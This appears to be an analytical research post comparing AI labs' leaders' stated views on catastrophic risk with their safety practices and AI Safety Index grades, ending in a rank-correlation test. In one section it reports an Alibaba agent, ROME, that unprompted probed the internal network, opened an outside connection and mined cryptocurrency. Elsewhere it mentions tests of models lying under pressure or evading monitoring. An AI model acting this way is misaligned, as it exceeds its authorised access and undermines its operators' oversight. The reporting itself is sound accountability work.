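Mistral, Cohere and xAI differ in their countries, customers and funding, so it is hard to isolate the effect of their founders' opinions. The Chinese labs Z.ai (formerly Zhipu), DeepSeek and Alibaba Cloud, which makes the Qwen models, are more alike. They work under the same national rules, all three have released open weights, and none had published a safety framework by June 2026, when the AI Safety Index stopped collecting evidence. But Z.ai's chief executive has signed a call to prohibit superintelligence, while the leaders of the other two have said little about its dangers.

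The three labs are still not perfectly matched. Alibaba is a large company with many other businesses, and Z.ai is a start-up. The Future of Life Institute also notes that Alibaba keeps its flagship model's weights private and publishes only less capable Qwen models, while Z.ai and DeepSeek publish their best models.

### What the three leaders have said

Zhang Peng, Z.ai's chief executive, signed the Statement on Superintelligence, which calls for a ban on building superintelligence until doing so has scientific and public backing. The statement appeared on 22 October 2025 with more than 800 signatories (The Nation, *Over 800 global tech leaders urge halt to development of superintelligent AI*, 2025). Zhang seems to have signed in November, because an article from 2 December says he signed "last month" (Cumming, *AI Company Safety Practices Fall Short of Public Commitments*, 2025).

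Zhang had sounded much less worried a few weeks before the statement appeared. When Z.ai released its GLM-4.6 model in September, he said that superintelligence was too vague a concept to put a date on. He thought that any version that existed by 2030 would probably surpass people only in some respects, according to Reuters' *Partial superintelligence by 2030?* (2025). These views are consistent with signing the statement, but someone who thinks full superintelligence is a long way off gives up little by endorsing a ban on it, and the ban would not affect the models Z.ai sells today. His signature is therefore weaker evidence of alarm than Elon Musk's decade of warnings.

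Alibaba's leaders rarely discuss catastrophic risk. NBC News' *China is starting to talk about AI superintelligence* describes a speech in which its chief executive, Eddie Wu, set out a "roadmap to artificial superintelligence" and largely avoided the question of how people would survive it. According to the article, Musk or Dario Amodei might have given the same speech. Both have put the chance of disaster at 10% or more, so one optimistic speech doesn't show that Wu sees no danger.

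DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, rarely speaks in public, though some of his staff have voiced worry about AI. The company also did not respond to questions about American claims that it helps China's military, or to security researchers who warned it about a data leak. Its silence about extinction is therefore weak evidence of what Liang believes. Alibaba's silence is slightly more informative because the company does sometimes respond publicly, as when it called a similar American allegation "completely false".

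### How Chinese rules affect what labs say and publish

American and European labs often publish safety documents voluntarily, while Chinese labs owe their main duties to regulators. They must file details of their algorithms, assess a service's security before launching it, record where their training data came from and make their models refuse certain requests. A company that breaks the rules risks a fine of up to 50 million yuan or 5% of its turnover, and regulators can suspend its service. The standard for the security assessment is officially voluntary, but regulators use it to judge compliance, so in practice companies have to follow it.

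A Chinese lab may therefore do a lot of testing for officials and publish none of the results. The Future of Life Institute suggests that this system may partly explain why Chinese companies make so few voluntary safety commitments.

However, very little of the required work concerns catastrophic risk. The Institute found no binding national rule that explicitly addresses the dangers of the most advanced models. A draft standard from Shanghai lists deception, self-replication and help with biological weapons as potentially dangerous abilities, but would require tests only for cyberattacks. The national AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0, from September 2025, recommends regular tests for loss of control but has no legal force. Chinese law may explain why the labs publish little, but it is no reason to assume they run biological-weapons tests in private.

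The three labs act alike where the law is binding. A 2025 standard requires visible labels on AI-generated content that could mislead people, and hidden data identifying the company that produced it. The Institute credits all three labs with marking their text, and found no such marks at Anthropic, xAI or Mistral. Each of the three companies has to label its output whatever Zhang, Wu and Liang think about superintelligence.

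The rules affect leaders' statements less directly. Through policy documents and senior officials' speeches, the state pushes companies to align publicly with its priorities, and companies that diverge risk losing subsidies and contracts. An executive may therefore avoid taking a position on a sensitive subject before the state has. Limits on contact with the press give executives and staff another reason to stay quiet.

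Extreme risk is not a forbidden subject, though. The Governance Framework 2.0 calls for preventing a loss of control that could threaten humanity's survival. MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026) collects other official statements, including the foreign ministry's 2023 support for talks on an international body to govern AI. In February 2026 the state newspaper China Daily published *Superintelligence development*, an interview about the superintelligence statement in which the researcher Zeng Yi explained why safety should come first. The interviewer was a commentator for People's Daily, the Communist Party's newspaper.

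So Zhang probably took little political risk by signing, and his signature may partly reflect what officials were already saying. Wu and Liang could probably have expressed some concern too, but they had several reasons to stay silent even if they took the risk seriously. Their silence is weak evidence that they dismiss the risk, much weaker than Arthur Mensch's repeated statements that extreme risks are science fiction.

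### Tests, safety teams and research

The Future of Life Institute gave all three labs an F for risk assessment. It found no published dangerous-capability evaluations for DeepSeek's V4 or Alibaba's Qwen 3.5 Max, whether for weapons, hacking, automated AI research, scheming or manipulation. Z.ai did only slightly better. In its technical report on GLM-5, it reported that the model scored 43.2% on CyberGym, a test of finding vulnerabilities in real software, but it presented this as a measure of ability and did not discuss what it would mean for safety. Z.ai also told the Institute that it had not commissioned any outside testing before release.

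Z.ai was the only one of the three to answer the Institute's survey, so much more is known about its internal arrangements. It has a Safety Center with at least ten technical staff, who work on immediate problems such as jailbreaks. Alibaba divides the work between a team for the Qwen models and the company's general security team.

In its answers about loss of control, Z.ai says it has an unpublished internal strategy for existential risk and a formal process for managing scheming and automated AI research when its own staff use its models. It keeps records of that use for at least 30 days and analyses them for abnormal behaviour by people or the AI. It also opposes training methods that might teach a model to hide its reasoning. Zhang's concern about superintelligence would explain these precautions well, and they are the best evidence in this comparison that a leader's belief affects practice.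 However, outsiders can't check them, and Alibaba and DeepSeek may take similar precautions without disclosing them.

The labs' published research suggests the opposite. Up to the end of May 2026, the Institute counted four papers from Alibaba on technical safety work relevant to extreme risks, and none from Z.ai or DeepSeek. Four is few compared with Anthropic's 46, but a lab worried about superintelligence could easily show it by publishing safety research. Of the three, only Alibaba did, and its chief executive avoids the subject in speeches.

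### Incidents and emergency plans

Alibaba also published an unusually frank paper about one of its own systems misbehaving. While its researchers were training an experimental agent called ROME, the agent started probing the company's internal network, opened a connection to an outside computer and diverted chips to mining cryptocurrency, all without being told to. Alibaba's firewall detected the activity. The Index's reviewers credited the company with handling the problem properly.

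This was a small, real example of the behaviour that worries people who fear loss of control. Alibaba's staff reported it even though the company's leaders are not known for warning about it. The company's size probably helped, since the research team relied on a big cloud provider's security systems to catch the agent.

The known incidents at the other two labs concern privacy. Researchers at the security company Wiz found that anyone on the internet could open a DeepSeek database of more than a million records, including users' conversations. DeepSeek had no security contact, so the researchers sent mass emails and guessed at employees' LinkedIn profiles. DeepSeek secured the database within about half an hour. A Chinese government agency named Z.ai's Qingyan chatbot for collecting more information than users had authorised. Neither case is much evidence about catastrophic risk, but DeepSeek's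 lack of a security contact would also have slowed down anyone trying to report a dangerous model.

It is unclear which lab has the best emergency plan in the Index's evidence on these labs. The plan includes the ability to return to an older model worldwide within 12 hours, a live drill in the past year, a named commander and round-the-clock contacts in government. The Future of Life Institute prints these details in Alibaba's row but attributes them to the company survey, which Alibaba did not answer. The plan is probably Z.ai's, because the Institute praises Z.ai's incident response elsewhere. If so, it can't cover downloaded copies of Z.ai's open models, which is an important gap.

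### Safeguards in the released models

Benchmarks avoid some of these problems because testers can run them without the company's cooperation. The table shows results for each lab's model in the Index. Higher scores are better on the first two tests, and lower scores on the other three.

| Test | Z.ai (GLM 5.1) | Alibaba (Qwen3.6 Max preview) | DeepSeek (V4 Pro) |
|---|---|---|---|
| HELM Safety: avoiding harmful output | 0.81 | 0.98 | 0.80 |
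| AIR-Bench: refusing requests that break laws or company policies | 0.94 | 0.86 | 0.78 |
| Hazardous virology questions | 98.4 | 99.5 | 100 |
| MASK: lying under pressure | 15.8 | 38.5 | 32.6 |
| Agent Red Teaming: resisting misuse and hidden instructions | 75.8 | no result | 90.9 |

Alibaba had the best HELM Safety score of any company in the Index, and Z.ai had the best AIR-Bench score. Z.ai's model also lied much less than DeepSeek's and Alibaba's. Working on honesty would make sense if Zhang cares about keeping advanced AI under control, but one good result could have many other causes.

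The virology result matters most for catastrophic risk. Lower scores are better, and these scores imply that all three models answered nearly every question that experts thought a model should refuse. Zhang's public concern therefore made almost no visible difference on this test. Claude Opus 4.7 scored 42.3, but Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 99.5, which was no better than the Chinese models.

The virology, MASK and agent tests belong to a set of six. On the five that all three labs' models took, Z.ai averages 50.3, DeepSeek 54.1 and Alibaba 56.3, where lower is safer, so Alibaba ranks last. Alibaba has no result for the sixth, the agent test. Including that test raises DeepSeek's average to 60.2, which makes Alibaba appear safer than DeepSeek.

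These scores also describe the models before anyone has modified them. The Institute found no tamper-resistant safeguards in any of the three labs' open models. Refusals are harder to remove from Alibaba's closed flagship, but the company's high HELM Safety score does not show how its downloadable Qwen models behave.

### Comparing the three scores

Z.ai scored 0.88 overall, Alibaba 0.87 and DeepSeek 0.47. If belief drove practice, Z.ai should be clearly ahead of both other labs. It is well ahead of DeepSeek, but its lead over Alibaba is far too small to be meaningful when reviewers choose their own weights for the evidence. Z.ai's and Alibaba's letter grades match in five of the six domains, and Alibaba does better in the sixth, governance. All three labs failed Existential Safety, where Zhang's concern should have helped Z.ai most.

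Z.ai might have finished just behind Alibaba, instead of slightly ahead, without the Index's credit for endorsing the superintelligence statement and answering the survey. The confusion over the emergency plan could also have changed the order, since the graders worked from the same evidence sheets.

DeepSeek's low score is hard to attribute to skipping the survey alone, because Alibaba also skipped it and scored almost twice as high. DeepSeek got a D- for current harms, while Z.ai and Alibaba each got a C-. Reviewers also gave Z.ai and Alibaba a little extra credit in the frameworks domain for having dedicated safety teams. The gap between Z.ai and DeepSeek is therefore consistent with the theory that leaders' beliefs matter, although two labs can differ for many reasons.

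A defender of that theory could add that Zhang's concern made up for Z.ai's smaller size and helped it match Alibaba, which can use its security staff and systems to protect its AI work while Z.ai has to build its own. This is possible, but Z.ai got most of its credit for openness and everyday product safety. It had no published tests for biological weapons, no outside testers and no safety research on extreme risks, which are the areas where concern about superintelligence should show.

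Z.ai also has commercial reasons to be open with foreigners. The US government put it on a trade blacklist in January 2025, saying that it was helping to modernise China's military, which Z.ai disputes. That September, Reuters reported that Zhang had said the company's overseas revenue was growing. Z.ai therefore benefits from answering an American non-profit's questions and signing its petition, regardless of what its chief executive believes about extinction.

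The labs' grades have also changed more than their leaders' positions. In the December 2025 edition of the Index, Z.ai and DeepSeek both got a D and Alibaba a D-. By July, Z.ai had fallen to a D- and DeepSeek to an F, while Alibaba's grade had not changed. As with xAI, the Index's two new indicators may explain some of the decline, but Z.ai's grade did not improve after Zhang's signature.

Z.ai's missing safety framework is the clearest gap between Zhang's words and his company's conduct. All three labs signed a set of Chinese safety commitments in 2024. Under these, they agreed to appoint someone responsible for safety and assess the misuse of AI in high-risk areas, but the commitments include no thresholds for stopping. Z.ai also signed the Seoul commitments, which gave it until February 2025 to publish a framework with such thresholds. Alibaba and DeepSeek were not among the original signatories.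 Z.ai was about nine months past the deadline when Zhang called for a worldwide ban on superintelligence.

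## Anthropic and Meta: changes within one company over time

Even the three Chinese labs differ in size, customers and openness. Following one company over several years avoids much of this problem, because its founder, home country and most of its business stay the same and so can't explain why its safety practice changed.

Comparing a company with itself over time is unreliable when several things change at once or the whole industry is moving in the same direction. Anthropic is easier to interpret because Dario Amodei has run it from the start and has given much the same warnings while it grew from a small lab into a leading one. At Meta, the head of AI, the release policy, the competition and the law all changed between early 2025 and late 2026, so the order of events matters.

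### What Amodei has said

Amodei was OpenAI's vice president of research until late 2020, when he left with several colleagues, including his sister Daniela. They founded Anthropic in 2021. In May 2023 he signed the one-sentence statement on extinction risk that Ilya Sutskever also signed. Two months later he warned a US Senate subcommittee that within two or three years AI could help many more people carry out large biological attacks. He gave his 10–25% estimate of the chance of a catastrophe that autumn, and by September 2025 he put it at 25%.

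Dario Amodei has written about AI's benefits as well as its risks. His October 2024 essay described how AI might cure diseases and reduce poverty, and explained that he dwells on the risks because they stand between people and that future. "The Adolescence of Technology", his January 2026 essay, returned to the dangers of AI systems that act against their makers' wishes, biological weapons, and the use of AI to seize power. In September 2026 he called for slower development, a call that Aidan Gomez of Cohere attacked.

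His warnings have therefore been steady for more than three years. But Semafor reports that early in 2026 he and the chief executive of Google DeepMind both suggested that no AI company could slow development on its own without regulation.

### Practices that fit his warnings

In September 2023 Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy, the first safety framework of its kind. The policy tied each threshold of dangerous ability, such as serious help with biological weapons, to a set of safeguards called an AI Safety Level. According to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research organisation GovAI, 11 other companies have since adopted similar frameworks.

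In May 2025 Anthropic activated the third level without knowing whether its models had crossed the threshold. Anthropic (2026) explains that the models passed most of the quick biology tests, so it could no longer make a strong argument that the risk was low. But passing those tests didn't show that the risk was high, and an extensive laboratory trial was also inconclusive. Anthropic treated this uncertainty as a reason to add safeguards, whereas Cohere had cited a similar lack of evidence as a reason to set biological weapons aside in its framework. Anthropic's decision is what one would expect if Amodei's concern were shaping its choices.

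The safeguards, which centred on filters for dangerous requests and answers, took a lot of work. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a personal post from February 2026 by the Anthropic employee who led that month's rewrite of the policy, describes the work. Engineers had to build the filters into the company's products and keep them cheap to run. Other staff had to deal with customers whose harmless requests the filters blocked, and with partner companies that sold the models on their own platforms.

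The employee believes that Anthropic's models would not have become so resistant to jailbreaks without something like the written policy, because the work needed help from busy people in many departments who disagreed about what was dangerous. If so, Amodei's concern as chief executive was not enough on its own, and had to be turned into a public target that the company would be embarrassed to miss.

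Anthropic has kept taking burdensome precautions. In 2026 it withheld its Mythos model from general release. According to the Future of Life Institute, Mythos had found thousands of previously unknown flaws in software, including major operating systems and browsers, and could write working attacks for them, in some cases for less than $50. Anthropic released a later model with more safeguards to the public. On 15 October 2026 it announced that six METR staff would have access similar to its own employees'. Anthropic can require narrow redactions in their reports but cannot veto the reports. Neither xAI nor Safe Superintelligence has announced an equally strong check.

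### How the pause pledge changed

Anthropic's promise to pause training is harder to explain by its founders' beliefs. The original policy, as quoted by PC Gamer, implicitly required the company to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if their growth outpaced its ability to follow its own safety procedures.

Anthropic loosened smaller parts of the policy first. In October 2024 it lengthened the maximum gap between full rounds of testing from three months to six, saying the shorter gap had left too little time to improve the tests. On 14 May 2025, eight days before it activated the third level, it decided that the level's security rules did not have to stop sophisticated insiders from stealing a model.

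On 24 February 2026, about a month after Amodei's essay, Anthropic replaced the pledge. Under version 3.0 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company promises to delay a model in only two situations, both involving "highly capable" models. The policy defines these roughly as models that could compress two years of AI progress into one.

- If Anthropic has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, it will wait until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. It may stop waiting if it no longer believes it has a significant lead.
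- If it has strong evidence that all competitors with such models can make that argument, it will wait until its own precautions are at least as good as theirs.

Neither promise covers a close race against a careless competitor, which is the situation Anthropic gives as its reason for the change. Its leaders would also be under the most pressure to release in such a race. If a competitor merely adopts a better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar cost, Anthropic promises a "significant effort" to match it but not a delay. Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on 8 July, still included the appendix on competitors.

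The rewrite also added obligations. Anthropic must publish a roadmap of safety goals and grade its own progress, and it must publish a report on its models' risks every three to six months. In some circumstances, outside experts must review these reports with little or no redaction, though Anthropic said in February none of its current models required such a review.

### Anthropic's reasons and its critics

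Anthropic mainly argues that if a careful company stops while others continue, the developers with the weakest protections will set the pace and the careful company will lose its chance to do useful safety research. It adds that governments have been slow to act and that some safeguards for future models may be impossible for one company to build. A study by the research organisation RAND, for example, found that nobody can currently protect model weights against the most capable state hackers.

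The employee who led the rewrite argues that Anthropic can be more honest about its risks under the new policy because the penalty for reporting bad news is smaller. Under the old policy, admitting that a model had crossed one of the higher thresholds could have forced Anthropic to stop, which would have badly hurt the company. The employee felt "an enormous amount of pressure" to conclude that the models lacked the relevant abilities, although they don't think Anthropic made any unreasonable calls.

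This is a good argument for changing who makes the judgement. If the prospect of a pause puts pressure on a company's own evaluators, the company could keep the option to pause and let outsiders decide when to use it. Anthropic now lets METR's staff see and criticise its work, but nothing it has announced lets them stop a release.

Critics mostly object to what the company gave up. thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, writes that Anthropic is abandoning hard commitments and will now release a model whenever it finds its own arguments reasonable. He credits the company for admitting this instead of quietly breaking the promise later. The Future of Life Institute's reviewers were harsher, saying that such changes had "undermined safety frameworks across the board", and the Institute told Anthropic to reverse this one.

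The timing also looks bad, because Anthropic dropped the promise when it might soon have had to keep it. According to the employee, the company's leaders saw a reasonable probability of reaching the higher thresholds within two years. The employee replies that waiting until the last moment would have sent a worse signal to other companies. They also say that the original policy was never meant to make one company pause alone, and that Anthropic is responsible for giving people the impression that it was.

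### What the change says about belief

Amodei's stated belief about the danger did not weaken before February 2026, and he called for a slowdown seven months later, so a loss of concern can't explain the change. The employee attributes the change to flaws in the policy that had become clear with use, and denies that a sudden jump in danger or new pessimism about regulation prompted it. Those flaws mattered more as the thresholds got closer, because keeping the pledge was about to become much harder.

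A pressure common to the leading labs explains the weakened pause pledges more simply than Amodei's beliefs do. Other companies, including OpenAI and Google DeepMind, weakened their pledges as well, and their leaders don't all share his views. Amodei's beliefs could still explain Anthropic's change, because he fears AI but also thinks that stopping alone would make things worse. Elon Musk may similarly think that he has to race, but this explanation is better supported for Amodei, because Anthropic has the alignment researchers and published tests expected of a lab that races out of sincere concern about AI.

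The pledge was also an untested promise, since Anthropic never had to pause under it. The company's observable testing and disclosure practices seem to have improved after the rewrite. Amodei's concern may well explain why Anthropic spends so much on filters, trials and outside scrutiny, but it did not preserve the one commitment that could have made the company lose its place among the leaders.

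### What Meta's leaders have said

Meta's founder and its best-known scientist both dismissed catastrophic risk for years. In 2017 Mark Zuckerberg said it was "pretty irresponsible" to drum up doomsday scenarios about AI. Yann LeCun, the company's chief AI scientist and a Turing Award winner, called fears of an AI takeover "preposterously ridiculous" in 2023. In October 2024 he told the Wall Street Journal that talk of AI as an existential threat was "complete B.S."

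Zuckerberg also argued strongly for open weights. In July 2024 he said that open models would be safer because more people could examine them. He added that Meta, unlike some of its rivals, does not depend on selling access to models for revenue.

A year later, Zuckerberg was more cautious. In Meta's *Personal Superintelligence*, a letter of 30 July 2025, he wrote that superintelligence would "raise novel safety concerns" and that the company would need to be careful about what it released openly. Nolan (2025), in *Zuckerberg says Meta needs to be ‘careful’*, took this as a sign that Meta might publish fewer models. Transformer's *Does Zuck believe in superintelligence?* expressed doubt that he meant much by "superintelligence". It repeated a report that, when recruiting researchers, he talked about how a self-improving AI would get very good at recommending Reels, Meta's short videos.

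Zuckerberg's fullest statement is Meta's *The Future is for Everyone*, an essay dated 10 August 2026. He is surprised that people building AI are so full of "doom", and doesn't understand why anyone who believed such things would rush to build it. But he also devotes a section to existential risk and accepts that AI could gain enough power to endanger humanity. This is very different from LeCun's position. Zuckerberg now belongs among the mixed founders, although he told Axios (*Zuckerberg*, 2026) that centralisation worries him more than any of the specific risks others discuss.

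Zuckerberg proposes a balance of power in which everyone has a superintelligent agent and the agents check one another, as people and companies do now. The argument is strongest for hacking, because a defender with a strong model can find and fix a flaw before an attacker uses it. It is weaker for biological weapons, because although a model may design a vaccine quickly, people still have to test it, manufacture it and give it to millions of others while the disease spreads. Zuckerberg wants tighter control of dangerous materials and faster approval of treatments. He also says society should adjust its strategy if harmful examples begin to appear, but the first attack with an engineered pathogen could be catastrophic before society has time to adjust.

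Zuckerberg himself sees a problem with the theory. An AI that improves itself could become so efficient that it outmatches all the others combined, even with a small share of the world's computing power. To prevent this, he wants the leading labs to keep most of their computing power working on people's goals. That requires competitors to restrain themselves together, which Anthropic says it cannot count on. Anthony Aguirre, who runs the Future of Life Institute, asked what makes Meta think anyone could control something so much more capable than people, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Zuckerberg manifesto pushes an open-source approach on AI* (2026).

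### Two Meta safety frameworks

Meta published its first framework on 3 February 2025, a week before the Paris summit, and tied it to the Seoul commitments. Both LeCun and Zuckerberg had a record of dismissing extreme risk by then, so the pledge explains the framework better than their beliefs do, as at Cohere. Their beliefs may still have affected its contents. The framework covered only hacking and chemical and biological weapons, and Meta said this focus avoided spreading effort across "theoretical risks" (Meta, 2025).

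The replacement came on 8 April 2026, along with a new model called Muse Spark. The table compares the two versions.

| | February 2025 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Dangers covered | Hacking, chemical and biological weapons | The same, plus loss of control |
| Test for the highest threshold | The model would "uniquely enable" a threat scenario | Continued development could "substantially contribute" to one, or deployment could uniquely enable one |
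| Response at that threshold | "Stop development" | "Develop with Mitigations" |
| Who approves a release | An unnamed leadership team | The Chief AI Officer or the Director of Alignment and Risk |
| Report on each frontier model | No specific commitment | A preparedness report on tests, safeguards and reasons for release |

Meta's 2026 *Advanced AI Scaling Framework* is better than its 2025 framework in most respects. It treats an AI that evades monitoring or behaves differently during tests as a possible route to catastrophe, an idea LeCun would presumably have considered absurd. It also closes a loophole in the 2025 framework, which counted a danger only if nobody could already cause it with existing tools and so left room for the marginal-risk argument. The new version measures danger against a world without general-purpose AI, so Meta can no longer dismiss a danger because a rival's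 model already poses it.

However, Meta's response to the highest threshold is now weaker. In 2025 Meta said it would pause development while it investigated, and would not resume until it had adequate safeguards. Now it may continue if safeguards reduce the risk to "acceptable levels", and Meta itself judges what is acceptable. The default has moved from stopping to continuing, although a strict reading of the two rules might lead to the same decision, since both require safeguards before work goes on.

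Meta has followed the new framework at least in part. Meta's *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI* (2026) describes tests of Muse Spark with and without its safeguards, including tests of whether it could act on its own in ways that would be hard to control. Meta's *Muse Spark Safety and Preparedness Report* (2026), dated 28 April, discloses evidence of an effect on the model's behaviour in 3 of 20 evaluations the company re-examined, though none of the three concerned dangerous abilities or the decision to launch. In July, Meta's *Muse Spark 1.1 Evaluation Report* (2026) disclosed that the next version had reached the "high risk" threshold before the company added safeguards. Meta released it after concluding that the safeguards had reduced the risk enough.

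### How much Meta improved

Meta rose from sixth to fourth place in the AI Safety Index between December 2025 and July 2026. Its grade went up only one step, from D to D+, while the two companies it passed, xAI and Z.ai, both fell. Still, the Future of Life Institute credited Meta's framework with more detail about how it identifies risks, and the April documents came out before the Institute stopped collecting evidence.

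Meta's score on the Index may also have risen because it closed its main model. Mistral complained to Axios that the Index penalises open models (*AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow*). If Mistral is right, some of Meta's gain came from how it released the model rather than from greater care. Outsiders can't tell how much without grades for individual indicators.

### What the order of events shows

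Meta's changes came in roughly this order.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| February 2025 | First safety framework |
| April 2025 | Llama 4, an open-weight model, disappoints many developers |
| June 2025 | Meta invests in Scale AI and hires its founder, Alexandr Wang |
| July 2025 | Zuckerberg writes that Meta must be careful about open releases |
| November 2025 | LeCun confirms that he is leaving |
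| January 2026 | California's law on frontier AI takes effect |
| April 2026 | Muse Spark, with closed weights, and the second framework |
| August 2026 | Zuckerberg's essay and a small open model, Muse Glimmer |
| October 2026 | Muse Spark Open, a large open model |

Wang's arrival is the best evidence that beliefs explain Meta's change. He joined Meta in June 2025, according to *Life After Llama*, an article on the company's change of strategy. Three months earlier, he had co-written a paper warning that advanced AI could help terrorists and escape human control. Zuckerberg's more cautious letter followed within weeks of his arrival, and the second framework gives the Chief AI Officer, Wang's post, authority over releases. Wang arrived early enough to have influenced both. LeCun's departure came after the letter, so it cannot have caused it, but it may have made the loss-of-control section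 easier to publish.

The same sequence of events also fits a commercial explanation. Meta hired Wang after Llama 4 had gone badly, as part of a $14.3 billion deal, and offered leading researchers hundreds of millions of dollars (Fortune, 2025). A company that has spent so much to catch up has an obvious reason to keep its next model from competitors. When Muse Spark launched, Meta said it had rebuilt its methods from the ground up and could match its previous model with less than a tenth of the computing power (Fortune, 2026), the kind of advance rivals would want to copy.

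California law may explain parts of Meta's framework better than its leaders' beliefs do. The law's definition of catastrophic risk includes a model that evades its developer's control, so the new section on loss of control brought the framework closer to the law. Meta also promises to give authorities summaries of the risks from models its staff use internally, which the law requires of large developers. Its promise to let staff report a "specific and substantial danger to the public health or safety" closely follows the law's wording. Wang may have welcomed these changes, but Meta would probably have made many of them even under a chief who disagreed with the law.

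Meta's return to open weights is more informative because fewer other things changed at the same time. Wang was still in charge, the California law was still in force, and Zuckerberg was still acknowledging the risks when Meta published the weights of an 816-billion-parameter model on 15 October. *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) describes the model as built for coding and work as an agent. A new concern about danger therefore can't fully explain why Meta had closed its flagship in April. Zuckerberg said Meta resumed because its new AI division was "up and running", which concerns the company's readiness rather than the models' safety.

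Competition gave Meta another reason to release Muse Spark Open. Lambert (2026), in *Meta shakes up the frontiers, open and closed*, estimates that without it and one other new American model, more than 20 Chinese open models would be better than the best Western one. Meta could therefore attract a lot of attention with a model that was no longer its newest. It had already released Muse Spark 1.3 without deciding whether to publish the weights, according to The Next Web's *Meta’s new AI model edges closer to OpenAI and Anthropic*. A firm believer in openness would have published those weights too, so Zuckerberg seems to support open weights only as long as they don't threaten Meta's lead.

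Zuckerberg has also promised that Meta's independent directors will approve the safety criteria for releases and review whether each model meets them. This could be a stronger check than the one at xAI, where Musk can overrule anyone. But Zuckerberg controls Meta's voting shares, so he can replace directors who say no.

Muse Spark Open is a good first case for Meta's framework. An earlier version of Muse Spark was high risk until Meta added safeguards, and some of these, such as monitoring live traffic, don't work on downloaded copies. The framework requires Meta to update its preparedness report when it opens a closed model. A convincing report has to show that the model stays below the high-risk threshold after someone deliberately retrains it to do harm.

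## Stated beliefs set against safety grades at nine companies

Meta's history shows how one company changed, but not whether labs with worried leaders generally have better safety practices. The July 2026 AI Safety Index allows a rough test across its nine companies. If beliefs predict practices, companies whose leaders warn of catastrophe should rank above the rest.

### Scores and belief codes

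The Future of Life Institute gave its graders a record of what each company's leaders had said about extreme risks. The codes below are a simplified reading of that record and are not the Institute's own. A company gets a 2 if its leader has warned of catastrophe, a 1 if the leader has a mixed record or has said almost nothing, and a 0 if the leader dismisses the danger. Google DeepMind gets a 2 because its head, Demis Hassabis, has said that the world should take AI's risks as seriously as climate change.

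| Company | Score | Score rank | Belief code | Belief rank | Reason for the code |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 | 1 | 2 | 3 | Amodei puts the chance of catastrophe at about 25% |
| OpenAI | 2.28 | 2 | 2 | 3 | Altman signed the 2023 extinction statement, though his tone has softened |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 | 3 | 2 | 3 | Hassabis signed the same statement and often discusses the risk |
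| Meta | 1.32 | 4 | 1 | 7 | Zuckerberg used to scoff at the danger and now partly accepts it |
| Z.ai | 0.88 | 5 | 2 | 3 | Zhang signed the call to ban superintelligence |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.87 | 6 | 1 | 7 | Leaders rarely mention extreme risks |
| xAI | 0.65 | 7 | 2 | 3 | Musk has called AI an existential threat since 2014 |
| DeepSeek | 0.47 | 8 | 1 | 7 | Liang is silent, though some staff voice concern |
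| Mistral | 0.33 | 9 | 0 | 9 | Mensch calls extreme risks science fiction |

Several of these codes are debatable. Hassabis runs Google DeepMind, but Sundar Pichai, who runs Google, told the 2025 Paris summit that the biggest risk could be missing out. Zhang's signature is much weaker evidence of alarm than Amodei's essays. Giving the silent companies a 1 is only a convention, since silence doesn't indicate a moderate opinion. The Institute's record includes a Reuters report that Beijing told DeepSeek not to speak to the media without approval, so Liang may have views he cannot share.

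### Calculating the correlation

Spearman's rank correlation measures how closely two rankings agree. It is 1 if they match exactly, −1 if one is the reverse of the other, and 0 if neither tends to rise or fall with the other. It uses only the order of the companies, which suits the belief codes because nobody knows whether the step from "dismisses" to "mixed" is as large as the one from "mixed" to "warns".

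Companies with the same code each get the average of the places they occupy. The five companies coded 2 occupy places one to five, so each ranks 3. The three coded 1 occupy places six to eight, so each ranks 7. Mistral ranks ninth.

The average rank in both columns is 5. Subtracting 5 from each of a company's two ranks and multiplying the results gives a product for that company. Anthropic's product is (1 − 5) × (3 − 5) = 8, which is positive because the company ranks high in both columns. xAI's is (7 − 5) × (3 − 5) = −4, which is negative because Musk warns of catastrophic risk but his company's safety grade ranks low. The nine products add up to 36.

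Dividing by the square root of the two columns' sums of squares, multiplied together, puts the result on the scale from −1 to 1:

ρ = 36 / √(60 × 48) ≈ 0.67

A common shortcut formula, based on the differences between ranks, gives 0.70, but it is exact only when there are no ties.

The coefficient of 0.67 is fairly high and appears to support the theory that belief drives practice, but four of the nine companies account for almost all of it. Mistral contributes 16 of the 36 points, the three leading companies together contribute 18, and the other five together contribute 2.

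### How the result changes with other choices

The next table repeats the calculation with different codes or fewer companies.

| Change | Correlation |
|---|---|
| None | 0.67 |
| OpenAI counts as mixed | 0.47 |
| Z.ai counts as mixed | 0.69 |
| OpenAI and Z.ai both count as mixed | 0.52 |
| OpenAI and Google DeepMind both count as mixed | 0.37 |
| Meta counts as dismissive | 0.56 |
| Alibaba and DeepSeek left out because their leaders are silent | 0.53 |
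| Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind left out | 0.46 |
| The same three and Mistral left out | 0 |

Recoding OpenAI changes the correlation more than recoding any other single company. Altman has both warned of extinction and reassured people, and moving OpenAI down one step removes almost a third of the correlation. Recoding Z.ai raises the correlation slightly, because Z.ai has a middling safety score and the average score of the worried leaders' companies rises without it.

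The last row is the strongest evidence against the theory. Without the top three companies and Mistral, five remain, in the order Meta, Z.ai, Alibaba, xAI and DeepSeek. Z.ai and xAI, the two with worried leaders, average 0.77, slightly below the 0.89 average of the three with mixed or silent leaders. Belief makes no visible difference among these five, so the whole relationship comes from the contrast between them, the top three labs, which are American and British, and Mistral, which has a sceptical leader and ranks last.

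Small differences in grades can also affect the correlation, because ranks ignore the size of a gap. Z.ai scored 0.01 higher than Alibaba. If they swapped places, the correlation for all nine companies would fall to 0.60.

### Removing the credit for warnings

The Risk Assessment grades offer a cleaner test than the overall scores because they leave out the Index's credit for leaders' warnings.

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all got a C+ in that domain, followed by Meta with a D+ and xAI with a D-. The other four failed. With the original codes, the correlation is 0.61, only slightly lower than before, so the credit for warnings does not explain most of the relationship. The correlation is similar, at 0.60, when the companies are ranked by their letter grades in the four domains other than Information Sharing and Existential Safety.

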